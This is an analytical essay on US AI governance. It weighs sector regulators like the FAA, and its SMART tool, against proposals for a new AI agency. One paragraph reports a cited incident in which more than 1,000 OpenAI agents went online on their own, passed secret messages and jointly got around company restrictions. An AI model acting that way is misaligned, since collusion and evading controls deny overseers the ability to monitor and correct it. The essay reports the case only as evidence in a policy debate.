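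Three days after the expansion, on 13 November, the FAA halted departures across the country for more than four hours. Rumours spread that SMART was to blame. Officials attributed the outage to overloaded switches and routers in the agency's old telecommunications network, while sources told CBS News that a network update had caused a reboot and crash (*FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights*). Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said at a briefing that SMART had no connection to STARS or ERAM, the main systems controllers use to follow aircraft, and could not have caused the failure (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*).

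Duffy's explanation is plausible, although the investigation was still open when he gave it. Because SMART is separate from those systems, a fault in the AI should not blank a controller's screen. But the separation does not prevent SMART from giving bad advice, which was the critics' main concern. The outage also makes their question about how SMART performs with degraded data more important. Duffy said radar data had become inconsistent that afternoon, and a planning tool that draws on 200 sources needs some way to recognise when one of them is wrong.

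The episode supports the critics in *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), who said SMART would not solve air traffic control's bigger problems, since better forecasts cannot repair routers or train controllers. Old equipment had just stopped departures nationwide, causing far more delay than the 30 hours SMART had saved.

House Democrats had already asked the GAO on 13 October to audit SMART, raising the possibility that it could "hallucinate safety-critical information", meaning present invented facts as real. How serious this risk is depends on what kind of models SMART uses, because a forecasting model can be badly wrong but does not invent text the way a chatbot does. In the October letter, they also asked the FAA to disclose which kind it uses.

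On 24 November, Ryan (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* that House Democrats were still seeking details of the tool's testing, training and oversight. A GAO audit would be carried out by an agency that neither bought SMART nor runs it. The GAO can publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order the FAA to switch the system off.

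## Existing regulators or a new AI agency

An AI agency with authority over the rest of the government could have demanded the FAA's safety review before SMART went into use. But the best-known American proposals for a new agency would have it oversee the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Corrigan and colleagues were writing about AI inside one regulated industry. The two camps are largely talking about different systems, so they disagree less than they seem to.

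### The case for existing regulators

Corrigan and colleagues prioritize speed. Companies are already building AI into their operations, and an agency with rulemaking power can start writing rules now. A new agency would need a statute, then money and staff. They expect the funding and staffing alone to take years, and think the agency would need even longer to establish itself in Washington.

They also argue that it is easier to teach industry experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry. An FAA engineer who knows how flight controls fail can learn how bad training data affects a neural network. A machine-learning specialist at a central agency would have to learn aviation, medicine, banking and every other industry. In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Corrigan and Daniels add that no single set of rules could suit every use of such a broad technology. An error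 rate that is tolerable when forecasting delays could be disastrous when landing an aircraft.

Finally, the CSET case study argues that existing regulators already have the legal powers, as the FAA does. It limits all of its arguments to the near term, and it leaves room for combining existing regulators with a new agency and for new powers over general-purpose systems such as chatbots. The exception for general-purpose systems looked minor in 2024, but by 2026 Congress was arguing mostly about general-purpose models, so the exception now covers the systems for which people want a new agency.

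### The case for a new agency

A sector regulator deals with an AI system only when somebody brings it into that sector. By then the developer has chosen the training data, decided what to test for and perhaps sold the model to thousands of other customers. In aviation, the FAA approves the design of a shared component such as an engine in its own right, before any airline flies with it, but no federal agency does the same for a general-purpose model.

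In 2023, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed to fill that gap. Their one-page framework, from Senator Blumenthal's office, would require companies that develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, companies would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, governing data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants and would run a public database of models and their failures. The senators also wanted strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff to prevent regulatory capture, a concern critics also raise about the FAA's closeness to the aviation industry.

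CSET had been open to a new AI agency. In its response to the framework, it noted that its executive director had told a House committee in June 2023 that the country might need a new body to check how AI is used and license AI software.

The framework overlaps awkwardly with sector regulation. It would also license models for "high-risk situations", such as facial recognition, and a neural network that steers an airliner is surely high-risk. Its manufacturer might need a licence from one agency and a certificate from another, and the senators did not explain which agency would prevail if the two disagreed.

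The bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026 goes much further. It would permanently ban artificial superintelligence, which it defines as a system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks or could plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, it would also pause work on any system trained with 10^25 or more computing operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI.

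Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that developers would have to submit their plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a model to the public. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the department would monitor the most advanced systems "at all stages of the lifecycle", which no sector regulator does.

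The sponsors' best evidence is an incident inside a laboratory. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Senator Sanders's office, describes how more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to get around the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. This happened without any airline, hospital or bank deploying anything, so their regulators would have had nothing to inspect. Prosecutors can use existing criminal law only after a company's agents have broken into someone's computers.

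Casar also argued, according to Roll Call, that no other industry lets companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept. This is true of aviation, where Boeing's employees do certification work for the FAA but Boeing does not set the acceptable rate of airliner crashes.

The bill has serious problems of its own. It would ban systems with "precursor" traits, including the capacity to deceive humans, which read literally could cover chatbots already on sale. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but told Roll Call that "a more measured approach" was necessary. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported for the Associated Press that the bill is also unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder measures.

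The FAA would keep most of its present work even if the proposal for a Department of Artificial Intelligence passed. The runway-alignment network and Collins Aerospace's cruising-altitude network both fall far below 10^25 operations. The department would matter to aviation mainly if a manufacturer built a product on a large general-purpose model. The FAA could test that product, but it would have no authority over the company that trained the model unless that company also applied for a certificate.

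### How fast the FAA moved

The FAA's record is a fair test of the claim about speed. According to Pham (2024), *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*, an advisory committee recommended in 2022 that the agency start work on AI assurance, and the FAA hired Trung Pham as its chief adviser on AI in June of that year. The FAA began planning the roadmap in January 2023 and writing it in May. After three internal reviews and two rounds of discussion with industry, it released the roadmap in August 2024, 26 months after hiring Pham.

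That is a long time for a nonbinding plan, and the policy statement and industry standard that should have followed it are both late. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, the FAA's counterpart, published its first AI roadmap in February 2020 and its first technical guidance in December 2021. It is also an existing sector regulator, so leaving AI to such agencies does not make delay inevitable, and the FAA already had the power to start earlier.

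A new agency would still have been slower. More than three years after Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework, Congress has not created the body they wanted. The senators seem to have looked for a quicker route. Their 2025 bill would require developers to put models trained with more than 10^26 operations through a federal evaluation programme. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) reports that the bill would fine developers $1 million for each day they operate a model without clearance. The Department of Energy has existed since the 1970s, and MacKenzie notes in *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* that the bill gives it the task of generating data to guide federal oversight.

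Sanders and Casar would deal with the delay by starting a pause at once, so nobody could build more powerful systems while the department was hiring. This would address the objection about speed, but with a large drawback. It would also give considerable power to whoever controls the hiring, since a president who wanted the pause to continue could leave posts vacant.

### Who has the experts

Corrigan and colleagues found that the FAA did not appear to employ the specialists it would need to update its rules for AI. The agency had already appointed Pham, who is listed on the FAA's *Artificial Intelligence* page as chief scientific and technical adviser for the field. This appointment is consistent with the finding, because one senior adviser can write a roadmap and direct research but cannot review every applicant's training data, rewrite the software guidance and check the work of manufacturers'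 delegates.

The FAA does not appear to publish a count of its AI specialists, so outsiders cannot easily tell how far it has closed the gap since 2024. The missing policy statement suggests the agency is still short-staffed, although slow government clearance could also explain the delay.

The shortage of AI experts weakens the argument that existing agencies have the expertise, since they have only the aviation half of it. The runway study needed someone who understood landings to recognise that bad steering could be catastrophic, and someone who understood machine learning to think of sorting the test images by time of day. Corrigan and colleagues are probably right that the aviation half takes longer to learn, but they admit in a footnote that their strategy depends on agencies having well-trained AI experts in house.

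A central agency would lack industry expertise, and it would have to recruit AI specialists from the same small pool as existing regulators. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up, warned in 2021 that a lack of talent would be the government's biggest obstacle to becoming "AI-ready" by 2025. A new agency that hired the few specialists already in government could leave the FAA worse off. But the argument for teaching industry experts about AI fails for general-purpose models, which aren't specific to any industry. Judging whether a model can help someone design a weapon or escape its developer's controls requires people who study models, and it makes sense to put them in one place.

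### What became of the testing standards

To set a safety threshold, an agency needs a way to measure whether a system meets it. Corrigan and colleagues found that standard tests for AI did not exist, and that an FAA and NASA effort to develop a certification framework was moving slowly and risked duplicating work elsewhere in government. They hoped that President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, EO 14110, would help. The order called for a "national surge" of AI talent into government and told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to produce guidance for developing AI safety standards. NIST had set up an AI Safety Institute to manage the work.

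They cautioned that the effect of these measures "remains to be seen". President Trump revoked the order about six months after they published, in January 2025, on his first day back in office. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) counts it among the "overreaching and harmful AI policies" he eliminated. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

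The testing work survived in a narrower form. In June 2026 Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to their most advanced models, largely for cybersecurity. The order also provides for classified benchmarks, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, a database entry whose machine-written summary an editor has not yet reviewed.

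Those tests will not help the FAA much. A benchmark for hacking ability does not measure how often a neural network will misjudge the runway at night, and a classified benchmark would be hard to use with a manufacturer. For aircraft, the FAA still depends on its own research and on the industry committee drafting ARP6983/ED-324. CSET may have expected too much of NIST, even under Biden. A central institute can settle how to measure a model's sensitivity to small changes in its input, for example, but the FAA would still have to decide how much sensitivity is safe on a landing approach.

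### Loper Bright

Since *Loper Bright* ended Chevron deference in June 2024, a judge has to find the best interpretation of an unclear statute, and may consider the agency's view but doesn't have to follow it. An agency that claims an old law gives it power over AI can therefore lose in court even if its argument is sensible.

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Corrigan and Daniels thought the ruling's effects were unclear. They suggested that it made existing powers "even more practical", because agencies using them would not have to spend scarce resources on new regulatory processes that companies might challenge in court.

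This is only partly right, because the age of a power matters less than how clearly Congress granted it. The Supreme Court accepted in *Loper Bright* that Congress may leave a decision to an agency. When a statute does so expressly, judges check that the agency has stayed within the grant and reasoned properly, but they do not make the decision themselves. The FAA has such a grant, because Congress requires it to set minimum safety standards for aircraft and their equipment. If an avionics company challenged a new rule on training data, the court would ask whether the rule was a safety standard for aircraft equipment, which the FAA could easily show, and whether the FAA had justified it.

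An agency that tried to license general-purpose models under a law against deceptive advertising would be in a far weaker position, since it would first have to persuade a judge that the law covers licensing at all. The Supreme Court also requires clear authorisation from Congress when an agency claims power over a matter of great economic and political importance, and control over the most advanced AI would surely qualify. For those models, *Loper Bright* is a reason to pass a new statute. That statute would also lead to lawsuits, because no court has yet had to decide what it means for a system to outperform people at "most" cognitive tasks. But if Congress explicitly gave the new agency the power to make rules, that power would be about as secure as the FAA's.

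### A central body for models, sector regulators for uses

Congress could have a central body regulate AI models and leave their uses to the agencies that already regulate each industry. The closest detailed proposal is the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft of more than 250 pages. According to the accounting firm EY, a bipartisan pair of House members released it in June 2026.

*Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Representative Obernolte's office, describes a bill that would establish CAISI by statute within the Commerce Department, with $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to CAISI within 15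 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Penalties for violations could reach $1 million a day. The main difference from the Blumenthal-Hawley and Sanders-Casar plans is that developers would not need the government's permission to release a model.

The draft would let CAISI hire technical experts at salaries above the normal federal scale, which addresses the talent problem. But CAISI would leave the auditing to private organisations that it licenses and developers hire. This carries a risk like the one seen with the 737 MAX, because the auditors would depend on the companies they audit for business. The auditors would be outsiders, whereas many of the FAA's delegates work for the manufacturer, and CAISI could revoke the licence of an auditor that failed to stay independent. However, the draft would also protect auditors from claims over losses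 that an audited model causes.

The draft leaves sector regulators alone, and that is the only way it combines the two approaches. For three years it would override state laws on developing models, but not state laws on using them, and it gives agencies such as the FAA no stated role. State attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports, but the summary mentions no such right for the FAA. If an avionics company built a cockpit assistant on an audited model, the FAA would have good reason to want the model's audit report. The draft would also let the Labor Department hire up to 20 AI experts, and a similar provision for safety regulators would cost little.

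### Federal policy in 2026

The Trump administration's stated position agrees with CSET's. In its March recommendations to Congress, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asks lawmakers not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely instead on "existing regulatory bodies with subject matter expertise" and industry-led standards. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the framework is not binding and does not direct agencies to take any particular regulatory action.

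The purpose is different, however. Corrigan and colleagues wanted agencies to use their powers sooner to manage the risks. The White House put its recommendation under the heading of enabling innovation and "American AI dominance", and asked Congress to have existing regulators support the deployment of AI. It asked for enough technical capacity to understand the most advanced models at national security agencies, but not at the FAA or any other safety regulator, although the policy depends on those regulators' expertise.

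The administration has also ruled out compulsory approval of general-purpose models. Before the June 2026 order, some officials had compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new medicines. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the final text explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or preclearance.

Trump signed another order on 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar introduced their bill. It makes "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, according to Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The new name does not give any agency more power over AI, but it makes the Sanders-Casar bill confusing to read, because the bill would ban "superintelligence" in a quite different sense.

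The White House announced a separate accord with six AI companies on the same day. Mascellino (2026) describes it in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them. For now, then, an aircraft manufacturer must satisfy the FAA before it can sell an airliner with a neural network on board, while the developer of a far more powerful general-purpose model can release it without federal approval.
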